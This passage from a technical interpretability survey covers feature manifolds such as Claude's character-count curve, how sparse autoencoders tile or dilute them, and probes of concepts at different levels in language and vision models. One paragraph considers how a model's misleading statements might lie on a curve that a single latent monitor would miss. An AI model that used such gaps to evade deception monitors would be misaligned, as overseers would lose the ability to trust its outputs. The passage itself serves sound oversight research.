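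On a plain circle of radius 1, though, 150 points are crowded, with neighbours only 0.04 apart. In a few more dimensions the curve can wind back and forth, which makes it longer and spreads the points out. This causes some interference, because counts that are far apart can end up with slightly similar representations. To test whether this shape depends on text, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

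Such a curve is a feature manifold. It has one intrinsic dimension, because a single number gives the position along it, but it curves through several dimensions of activation space.

### Ten latents, six dimensions, one quantity

To find the curve in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of these averages, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The first six components capture 95% of the variance, and within them the 150 averages trace a twisting curve. A linear probe had already predicted the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so someone who used only the probe could easily have concluded that the model represents the count along a single direction.

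They also had a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its latents follow the count. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two are active, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The sum of the ten latents' contributions closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

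Two interventions support the claim that the model uses this subspace. When Gurnee and colleagues set the six-dimensional part of the activations to zero, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they changed whether the model broke the line by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count, only within the six dimensions.

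Dictionaries of other sizes contained latents with very similar ranges, so adding latents did not divide the character count more finely here. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. Some latents did split by line width. Three of them cover roughly 20 to 45 characters: one fires whatever the width, one fires more on long lines, and one fires mostly when the margin is close. These latents are narrower because they also depend on a second quantity, and they don't divide the count any further.

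### The same curve in open models

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so other researchers looked for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers five model families and uses text with lines of up to 150 characters. Models that predicted line breaks well had smooth, ordered curves, and in most of them three principal components accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance between counts. GPT-2 models got only 12% to 20% of the line breaks right. T-Tech examined the curve in one of them, and it was much messier. Pythia-410m is smaller than the largest GPT-2 but got 64% right, so size does not explain the difference.

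Public SAEs for Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 also had latents that fire most at a particular count and less on either side. This evidence is only correlational. Part of the curve's shape may come from the setup, because in the stronger models it made about one full turn over 155 characters, close to the line width the researchers had chosen.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report a causal test on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main components increased the error in placing line breaks at every width they tried, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied the resulting helix into the original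 model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other changes made by the training, so the helix is only part of the mechanism.

A related curve appears in other counting tasks, as described in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for sentences of a given number of words and found three attention heads that track how close the end is. When the prompt instead contained random strings of equal length, the same heads compared the current position with the length of the earlier strings. Both quantities lay on curves that matched up where position equalled length, much as in Claude.

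### How an SAE tiles a curve

Covering a manifold with many latents, each active on one stretch, is called tiling. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, but SAEs with 8 latents had a lower loss than those with 4, and SAEs with 24 had a lower loss still.

The sparsity penalty accounts for this, just as it favoured one latent for "blue square" over two separate ones. A point at 45 degrees costs the four-latent SAE a total strength of 1.41, while a latent aimed straight at the point would need only 1. With $n$ evenly spaced latents and perfect reconstruction, the lowest possible total strength, averaged over the circle, is

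$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This comes to 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Adding latents always lowers the figure, but the reductions shrink quickly. A researcher who saw only the latents might report 4 concepts, then 8, then 24, although the circle has no parts.

Michaud and colleagues also work out when tiling would use up the latents that rarer features need. Suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on one very common manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. A large $\alpha$ means that features get rare quickly, and a small $\beta$ means that further tiling keeps paying off. The $n$-th latent on the manifold lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while a latent for the $i$-th feature lowers it in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation,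 the last latent of each sort brings the same gain, so

$$i \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, the exponent is below 1, and the manifold takes up a larger share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

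Nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. A speculative estimate of $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, which is larger than that $\beta$ and would be a problem. They also estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, but that figure is doubtful. The frequencies fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, but under their formula the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which is steeper than −1 for any positive $\alpha$.

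The best argument against the worry comes from another toy experiment. When the points varied in strength between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is likely because a latent fires above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is low enough for the latent to fire on a point of strength 0.5 at the center of its range, it also fires on points of strength 2 up to 75 degrees away, so it can't cover just a narrow range of directions at every strength. Michaud and colleagues think that varying strength is the more realistic case.

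Heavy tiling should produce near-duplicate directions, so they also looked for these in trained SAEs. Gemma Scope SAEs had very few, and in the SAE they checked, the duplicates were paired with latents that never fired. The low count rules out only very fine tiling, because the cosine threshold for a near-duplicate was 0.97, and even 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle would have neighbours with a cosine of 0.966. An image model, Inception-v1, had many more near-duplicates, but those could be redundant copies.

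*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives more direct evidence for known quantities. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues examined how SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B represent manifolds for temperature, age, colour, dates and several other properties. An SAE could represent each manifold compactly, with a few latents that span its dimensions and fire together, or tile it with latents that rarely overlap. All five SAE designs fell between these, spreading each manifold over far more latents than it has dimensions. The latents were partly redundant, some covering broad ranges and others narrow ones. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution.

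### Must one-direction latents split?

Bhalla and colleagues proved that a compact solution is possible under certain conditions, but their trained SAEs did not find it. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that the problem is giving each latent a single direction, and they describe two mechanisms.

One is geometric. Take a feature of fixed strength $t$ that can point anywhere in a space of $d$ dimensions, and suppose that at most $k$ latents may fire on it at once, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To rebuild every case with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the SAE needs at least

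$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a three-dimensional feature and one active latent, making the error ten times smaller raises this minimum a hundredfold. But the problem disappears once $k$ reaches $d$, because $d$ directions then span the whole space. (An SAE needs up to $2d$, since its latents can't be negative.) Real SAEs allow dozens or hundreds of active latents, although all the features present have to share them, so geometry alone rarely forces a split.

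The other mechanism is the sparsity penalty. As on the circle, the penalty is larger for points between the axes than for points along them. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if an SAE has the correct directions and one spare latent, rotating that latent towards a diagonal eventually lowers the loss. They conclude that training keeps adding directions until their number is exponential in $d$.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem shows that the correct directions are not optimal, but not that gradient descent would move away from them, because the loss can stay flat at the start of the rotation. The theorem also assumes a fixed strength and the best possible code for every input, which an SAE's simple encoder may be unable to compute. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments with varying strength, trained SAEs stopped at about $2d$. So splitting a multi-dimensional feature among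 one-direction latents can lower an SAE's loss, but trained SAEs don't always do it.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead replace each latent with a small group of directions. The SAE keeps only the most active groups and doesn't penalize individual directions within a group, so cutting up a manifold no longer improves sparsity. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group.

On GPT-2, the subspace-aware SAE had a mean absorption rate of 6.6% on the first-letter test, compared with 37.2% for a standard SAE trained on twice as much text. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 18.3% and 24.0%. When every design was trained on the same GPT-2 data, the subspace-aware SAE had less than half the absorption of the next best design (0.046 against 0.114), but its reconstruction was slightly worse. That comparison left out Matryoshka SAEs, which also greatly reduce absorption.

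One group of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons. Earlier researchers had found these concepts spread over 35 ordinary latents. The single group is tidier, but it merges four concepts that people distinguish. The designer chooses how many directions a group may have, so the level now depends on the size of the groups instead of the size of the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi add that finding a subspace doesn't reveal how values are arranged inside it, and that they still had to inspect many groups by hand.

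### Telling a tree from a continuum

Days of the week show how hard it can be to tell a hierarchy from a continuous concept. The GPT-2 weekday latent that split into Monday, Tuesday and the rest looks like a parent with seven children, while Bhalla and colleagues found the days arranged in a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. Both descriptions can be right. The average of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre, so the direction of the centre can stand for "weekday" while the position on the circle gives the day. The parent is then a real category, and its children are neighbours on the circle instead of separate kinds.

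Counting dimensions helps when a concept has many values. If 150 children had unrelated directions, their averages would span about 149 dimensions, whereas the 150 character counts need about six. The contrast is much weaker with only seven days. The children in a real tree may also have overlapping directions.

Another clue is the order in which latents overlap. Along a continuum, each latent should rise and fall smoothly and share inputs mainly with its neighbours, as the ten latents for character count do. The breeds under "dog" need not form such a sequence. To see this pattern, a researcher has to guess the quantity and sort the inputs by it. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood how they differed only after testing them on text with known counts.

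Comparing the latents' directions is less useful. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried five ways of sorting them back into families. Sorting them by the similarity of their directions failed. Sorting them by how often one latent fires when another does worked, as did using a statistical model of which latents favour or suppress one another. The test was small, and these methods identify families without showing their shape. For example, latents that cover distant parts of a curve rarely fire together, but the same is true of latents for separate categories, such as beagles and poodles.

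Steering can test whether activations between two values of a concept represent intermediate values. There may be none between "beagle" and "poodle", for example. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step along the temperature curve, and the model's preferred words changed smoothly from cold to hot. However, they built the path from the average activations of successive temperature ranges, so intermediate temperatures were bound to appear along it. A stricter test would leave out a range, interpolate across the gap, and check whether the model produces the missing values.

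Finding the same cuts in different dictionaries is weak evidence that they mark real categories. The cuts in Claude's character count are arbitrary, yet they hardly moved from one dictionary to another. Some quantities do have levels of their own, such as calendar years, whose levels come from the way people write numbers. On the curve for years, many SAEs had latents that fire on a particular final digit, and so every ten years, alongside others for the decade.

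### From counts to abstract concepts

Character count is close to an ideal case because it has an obvious order, a program can label it without error, and models are trained on vast amounts of text in which it matters. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first, because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They expect the geometric approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

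Some early results suggest that models represent such concepts along curves. Bhalla and colleagues found a continuous arrangement for political bias. Their search for related latents also found one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is, which nobody had labelled in advance. But the texts for political bias came from a dataset built to vary along that scale, which makes a curve easier to find. The steering experiments covered only temperature, age, years, colours and days, so they don't show that the model uses either of the abstract curves.

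Some aspects of lying might vary continuously, such as how misleading a statement is or how confident the speaker is that it is false. Moving from falsehood in general to flattering one user is different, because each step adds a condition instead of increasing an amount. The claim that truth directions vary by degrees in how general they are therefore needs separate evidence.

If a model does use a curve to represent how misleading a statement is, an overseer could not rely on a single latent to detect misleading statements. A latent that covers the middle of the curve would fire on moderately misleading statements but not on the worst ones, just as the latent for 35 to 55 characters does not fire at 100. The overseer would have to estimate where a statement falls on the whole curve, using all the latents that cover it or a probe trained on the full range.

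## What do probes find at different levels?

A probe's level of detail depends on the labels the researcher chooses, whereas an SAE's latents depend on its size and loss as well as on the network. Researchers can compare levels within the same activations by training some probes on coarse labels and others on fine ones. They have done this for both extent (how much of a text a property covers) and generality.

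### Fast and slow signals in BERT

A word's part of speech lasts for one word, while a document's topic can last for pages. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, separated fast and slow properties in BERT, a Google language model that fills in masked words. They treated one neuron's activations on successive tokens as a signal, like the samples in a sound recording, and wrote it as a sum of waves. If the neuron's activations on the $N$ tokens of an input are $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the weight on wave $k$ is

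$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t \cos\frac{\pi k\,(2t-1)}{2N}$$

The filter sets the weights of frequencies outside a chosen band to zero and turns the rest back into a sequence of activations. Probes trained on the filtered activations of all 768 neurons in a layer had to identify each word's part of speech, the type of utterance it belonged to (such as an apology or a hedge), or the topic of the whole document.

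| Band | Waves | Tokens per cycle | Task that did best in this band |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | – |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Type of utterance |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | – |
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or constant | Topic |

The cycle lengths come from the formula, in which wave $k$ repeats every $2N/k$ tokens and $N = 512$. They are about four times as long as the ones Tamkin and colleagues list. Their list includes a cycle of less than two tokens, which is impossible.

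Compared with unfiltered activations, the high band did slightly worse on part of speech, the middle band did about as well on utterances, and the low band did much better on topic. The topic result is not very surprising, because wave 0 is the average over the whole input. A probe on a single low-band activation therefore effectively has information from the entire document.

The prism layer builds these filters into the model. It divides the neurons of BERT's last layer into five groups and restricts each group to one band. After further training on masked words, topic accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary BERT with the same extra training. Accuracy was also higher on utterances (54.0% compared with 47.1%) but slightly lower on part of speech (94.4% compared with 95.9%). The groups specialized. On its own, the slowest group scored 45.1% on topic and 16.8% on part of speech,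 while the fastest scored 5.3% and 84.1%. The model also predicted words better inside a gap of 100 masked tokens, where it had only distant context.

Tamkin and colleagues chose to use five bands and set their boundaries with a simple rule that makes each band about four times as wide as the next slower one, so their results don't suggest that BERT itself has five levels. They point out that the boundaries could just as well vary smoothly from neuron to neuron.

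### Latents that stay active

More recently, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that meaning changes little from one token to the next, while grammar changes quickly. They reserve 20% of the latents for slowly changing properties and train them as the inner dictionary of a two-level Matryoshka SAE.

An extra loss keeps the slow latents steady. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the strengths of the slow latents on a token from text $i$, let $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ be their strengths on the token before it, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The main term, for a batch of $N$ such pairs, is

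$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

The loss falls when a token's slow latents resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could minimize the loss by keeping the slow latents constant everywhere.

On Gemma 2 2B, probes could identify the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better from these latents than from BatchTopK or Matryoshka latents. Part-of-speech results and reconstruction were about the same. The separation between slow and fast latents is only partial, because the slow ones carry about as much grammatical information as the fast ones.

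Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues also used the latents to study a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two chatbot responses. Latents for crime and violence were more active on the rejected responses, but so were latents for formal language and transition words, which have no obvious connection with harm. This was because the rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for the chosen ones. A model trained on this data might therefore learn to prefer short answers.

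The designer's choices affect the level here too. When the loss compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbour, the score for identifying the question rose by 0.11 and the score for part of speech fell by 0.10. This design makes only one division, between slow and fast, and Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues leave separate levels for sentences, paragraphs and books to future work. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since applied temporal SAEs to the reasoning that models write out before answering.

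### How "mammal" relates to "animal"

For generality, the best-known result comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns a language model's last step, which compares the final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The log odds of one token over another are

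$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big)$$

Suppose we add a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to $\lambda$ to make animal words more likely. If it represents only "animal", it should not favour dogs over parrots, so it must have the same dot product with every animal word. From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

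The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that sets mammals apart. The theorem assumes that such vectors exist. It also needs a suitable measure of angle, which can be approximated by whitening the token vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction). Without whitening, the measured vectors are not perpendicular.

They tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to zero, and Llama 3 8B gave similar results. Adding a vector that moves from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the odds of reptile words over mammal words hardly changed. The change is just the dot product between the added vector and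 the token vectors, so it doesn't test anything in the layers below, even though the setup resembles a steering experiment.

The zero cosine is also easier to get than it seems. Suppose that words have random, mutually perpendicular vectors of squared length $d$, and that a category's vector is the average over its words. If the parent has $N$ words, and $n$ of them belong to the child, then

$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = \frac{d}{N}, \qquad \ell_{\text{child}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = \frac{n d}{nN} = \frac{d}{N}$$

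The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent, whatever the categories mean. Park and colleagues saw this when they shuffled the word vectors and the cosines stayed near zero. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's. The cosines for the real vectors still stayed near zero, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2.

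*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, found similar patterns for nonsense categories and for untrained token vectors. It argues that whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular. With as many dimensions as tokens, they would be exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would pass. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so this holds only approximately. The critique is a good reason to distrust plots of a few categories, but it is a weaker objection to the 70% test, because shuffled words are in effect hundreds of nonsense categories, and they failed. A separate objection still stands, which is that words for joy scored near zero on the sadness vector, where one would expect opposites to score below zero.

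Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but dispute why it exists. They observe that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. A simple model built only from this pattern also gives near-zero cosines, even with the 70% procedure. So the geometry could be a by-product of which words appear together, rather than a way for the model to adjust "animal" without disturbing "mammal".

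Their theory also predicts that splits are ordered from broad to fine by how much variance they account for. In a small tree that divides organisms into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish, the largest source of variation, apart from a component that depends only on depth in the tree, separates plants from animals. The splits between birds and fish and between flowers and trees come next. With the exponential curve they fitted, the first split accounts for about 1.5 times as much variance as either of the others. Nava and Wyart found this coarse-to-fine pattern in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, and in Gemma 2B's token vectors. A word2vec embedding with few dimensions would keep the broad splits and lose the fine ones. But the theorem only establishes the order of the splits, not a gap between one level and the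 next.

These results concern fixed token vectors, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar geometry in the model's layers. The average cosine between parent and child was about 0.72, and the difference between their vectors was nearly perpendicular to the parent's. If both held exactly, the difference would be about as long as the parent's vector. Siblings' differences from their parent had an average cosine of about −0.30. Averaging could again explain some of this. If a parent's vector is the mean of its children's, their differences from it must sum to zero, so those differences will tend to point away from one another.

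### Do coarse distinctions come first?

If broad splits account for more of the variation in text, a network might learn them earlier. Two studies of training support this. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked the next-token predictions of GPT-2 Small and found that behaviour typical of a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to one word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models acquire broader semantic categories faster, and suggests that they learn to tell verbs from other words before learning tense.

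The interval may be very short, though. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed 35 categories of words in Pythia-160m and recorded when a probe could first reliably detect each one. All 35 became detectable between training steps 128 and 1,000, and 19 of them did so at the same saved checkpoint, step 256. The checkpoints are too far apart to reveal any order among those 19. In the larger Pythia-1B, the categories became detectable between steps 128 and 2,000.

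There is less evidence for layers. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, gave seven open models 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The same labels group into seven families and four broad sentiments, so one set of activations can be tested at three levels. When an algorithm clustered the activations without seeing the labels, the clearest division was into two groups, roughly positive and negative. It took 13 to 17 clusters to match the 28 labels almost as well as possible, and two to four to match the sentiments. Linear probes could still recover much of the fine detail that the clusters missed.

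The clusters matched the 28 labels best at 76% to 94% of the way through the models. This would fit a coarse-to-fine progression only if the coarse labels had peaked earlier. Labels that are coarse in extent don't seem to follow that order. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), probes for a text's genre improved in deeper layers, although genre is a property of the whole document.

A coarse label can be easier to read than a fine one without appearing earlier. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) probed a model that fills in a masked text over many steps. Accuracy on part of speech rose from 57.9% to 60.2%, and accuracy on the exact word rose from 13.4% to 15.5%. Accuracy was higher for the coarse label throughout, but neither changed much. Predicting the word was also harder, because there were about 3,400 possible answers and a third of the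 test words had never appeared in the probe's training data. On the emotion labels, too, mistakes such as confusing fear with nervousness don't count against a model on a coarser scale. When Iyer and colleagues asked models for one of 28 emotions and converted the answers to four sentiments, five of the six larger models did at least as well as when asked for a sentiment directly.

### What a successful probe leaves open

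A probe can succeed at a level that the network does not represent separately. Suppose a network gives each dog breed $i$ its own perpendicular direction $b_i$ of length 1, and has no direction for dogs in general. A probe with

$$w = \sum_i b_i$$

scores 1 on every breed and 0 on every cat, so it detects dogs perfectly. Now suppose that another network has directions for "dog", "small" and "hound" but none for "beagle". If beagles are the only small hounds it knows, a probe that adds the three directions scores 3 on a beagle and at most 2 on anything else. A threshold of 2.5 then detects beagles perfectly. In both cases the probe has combined the network's features into a concept that the researcher supplied.

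One way to tell these networks apart from ones with a direction for the label itself is to test whether a probe transfers. A researcher can train a "dog" probe on spaniels and terriers, then try it on beagles. If every breed has its own perpendicular direction, the probe gives beagles a score of zero, whereas a probe that found a shared "dog" direction would also detect beagles. Researchers test truth probes similarly, by training them on one kind of falsehood and testing them on another. Successful transfer isn't conclusive, because the probe might have learned something else that the breeds share, such as appearing near the word "leash".

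Erasure goes a step further. The researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

$$x \leftarrow x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

Removing a direction learned from spaniels and terriers should also disrupt what the model does with beagles if that direction is the network's general "dog" direction, but not if the network represents each breed separately. Removing a random direction for comparison, and checking behaviour unrelated to dogs, helps rule out general damage to the model.

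Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) combined transfer with intervention in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in the intermediate layers of four models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's, and used it to find a direction for each parent. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations the model already knew.

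The experiments measured whether the directions identified the right parent and whether editing activations with them could change the model's answer. For example, an edit on the prompt "Paris is part of" subtracted the direction for France from the activation on "Paris" and added the direction for Germany. The edit succeeded if Germany became a more likely answer than France.

| Hierarchy | Llama 3.2 3B: parent identified | Llama 3.2 3B: answer changed | Qwen3 14B: parent identified | Qwen3 14B: answer changed |
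|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |

Shuffling the parents' labels reduced accuracy to below 2% in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length changed the answer only 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for the fitted ones. The directions therefore capture real relations, but how accurately they identify a relation poorly predicts how often they change the answer. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. The model had learned these relations, so its answers presumably depend on something that the directions miss.

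Changing an answer at one level also doesn't show how that level is connected to the others. Sakata and colleagues therefore edited only the direct parent and checked what the model predicted about broader categories. If an edit moves Paris from France to Germany, the model should still place it in Europe, but if the edit moves Paris to Japan, the continent should change too. The edits partly had the right effects, and their success varied between models and hierarchies.

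## Do vision models have a preferred middle level?

The geometry that Park and colleagues found in language models has the same form at every level, so no level is special. People, however, favour a middle level. Most people shown a photograph of a beagle say "dog" rather than "animal" or "beagle". If vision models also had a preferred level, researchers would know which level to search first for a concept, at least for objects.

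In images, extent becomes spatial scale, which runs from an edge to a part, an object and a whole scene. Generality, or semantic scale, still runs from "animal" to "dog" to "beagle". Either scale can easily change without the other. A beagle that fills the photograph may cover a thousand times as many pixels as a beagle on the horizon, and "animal", "dog" and "beagle" all apply to the same pixels. A small patch of spotted fur may be enough to identify a Dalmatian, while recognizing a kitchen can require most of the picture.

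### Choosing a scale by blurring

Scale-space theory gives a way to choose a spatial scale. The idea is to blur an image by increasing amounts and follow which structures survive. Andrew Witkin developed it in the 1980s for one-dimensional signals. As the blur increases, small segments of the signal merge into larger ones, and the mergers form a tree. For an image $f$, the blurred version at scale $t$ is

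$$L(x; t) = \int f(x - \xi)\, g(\xi; t)\, d\xi$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with variance $t$, so the blur has a width of $\sqrt{t}$ pixels.

Blurring an image still leaves the choice of scale open. Lindeberg (1999), in *Automatic Scale Selection as a Pre-Processing Stage for Interpreting the Visual World*, looked for bright ridges in a photograph of an arm. At blur level $t = 1$, the detector responded mostly to noise. At $t = 16$ it found the fingers, and at $t = 256$ the whole arm. No single scale suited every structure, so Lindeberg chose a scale for each one by finding the amount of blur at which the detector responded most strongly.

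A bright spot shows how this works. Suppose that its brightness follows a Gaussian with variance $t_0$. Blurring adds the variances, giving $t_0 + t$. A standard spot detector, the Laplacian, adds up the second derivatives of brightness, and at the centre of the spot its strength is $1/\big(\pi (t_0 + t)^2\big)$. This only falls as the blur increases, so the detector would always favour the unblurred image. Lindeberg compensates by multiplying by $t$:

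$$\frac{t}{\pi\,(t_0 + t)^2}$$

The normalized response rises from zero, peaks at exactly $t = t_0$, and then falls. For a spot with $t_0 = 16$, it is about 0.0032 at $t = 4$, 0.0050 at $t = 16$ and 0.0032 at $t = 64$. The location of the peak therefore gives the spot's width. Enlarging the image threefold triples the selected width. When Lindeberg tracked corners through 65 frames of video, a tracker with fixed scales lost three of ten features that one with adaptive scales kept.

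No such rule exists for choosing a dictionary size. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues stitched together, the error fell with every increase in size, so the error curve did not identify a best size. The Laplacian has the same problem before normalization. An SAE counterpart to the normalized Laplacian would be a score for a single concept that rises and then falls as the dictionary grows. The peak should also move predictably when a known property of the concept changes, such as how often it occurs.

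Even in images, the rule doesn't always select a single scale. In *Scale Selection*, Lindeberg (2014) shows a lamp that produces two peaks, one for the whole lamp and a finer one for the bulb inside it. The selected scale also depends partly on convention. The general method multiplies each derivative by $t^{\gamma/2}$, and Lindeberg sets $\gamma$ so that the selected width matches the actual width of an ideal example of each structure. This gives $\gamma = 1/2$ for edges and $3/4$ for ridges. With the edge setting, the ridge detector would select half the correct $t$. But for any $\gamma$ that gives a peak, the selected width still grows in proportion to the object's size.

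An object can have a characteristic size even if images in general do not. Lindeberg shows that if an image's power falls as the inverse square of spatial frequency, as it often roughly does in natural images, the total strength of its normalized derivatives is the same at every scale. So searching for a single best scale may fail across a whole collection of photographs even though it works around each object.

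All of this concerns size. Blurring can separate a finger from an arm, but it can't choose between "dog" and "beagle".

### How layers mix spatial scales

A convolutional network computes each value from a small window of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 windows, a value depends on 5 × 5 input positions after two layers and 7 × 7 after three. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and attention lets each patch use information from all the others from the first layer. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes measurements by Raghu and colleagues (2021) as showing that the area features cover grows gradually in convolutional networks, while the lower layers of vision transformers already contain a good deal of information about the whole image.

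One layer can also work at several spatial scales. InceptionV1, an early convolutional network, applies windows of different sizes in parallel. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on one such layer and found that the latents concentrated on its 5 × 5 windows were disproportionately curve detectors. The most concentrated latent had about 80% of its positive weight on those windows. Many others were probably spread across windows of several sizes.

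Du and colleagues found that middle layers match brain recordings better than other layers. They used a public dataset of electrode recordings from ten people looking at photographs. For each person, they trained a small network to turn a recording into a vector that matched a vision model's activation for the same photograph. They then used new recordings to pick the right photograph out of 200, each showing a different kind of object. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

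Layer 28 of InternViT, a large vision transformer, gave the right photograph 82.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the best earlier method. Every vision model tested did better with a middle layer than with its final output. The gap was largest for DINOv2, whose best middle layer scored 58.4 points above the final output's 17.5%. The best depth varied from about a third of the way through one model to 60% of the way through InternViT. Combining four neighbouring InternViT layers raised accuracy to 90.8%, so no single layer contained all the useful information.

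Du and colleagues compared the layers on the test photographs, which inflates the best layer's score, but choosing the best of about ten layers could hardly produce a gap of 58 points. A more serious complication is that the two vectors summarize the image differently. For transformers, the middle-layer vector is an average over patches, while the final one is a single summary token. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from depth.

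The results also suggest that a patch in an early transformer layer still mostly represents its own part of the picture, even though patches can exchange information from the start. At an early layer of InternViT, a plain average over patches gave 47.4%, while learning which patches to emphasize in each photograph gave 78.1%. Keeping only the central quarter of the patches added 15.6 points. That benefit shrank with depth and vanished in the deepest layers.

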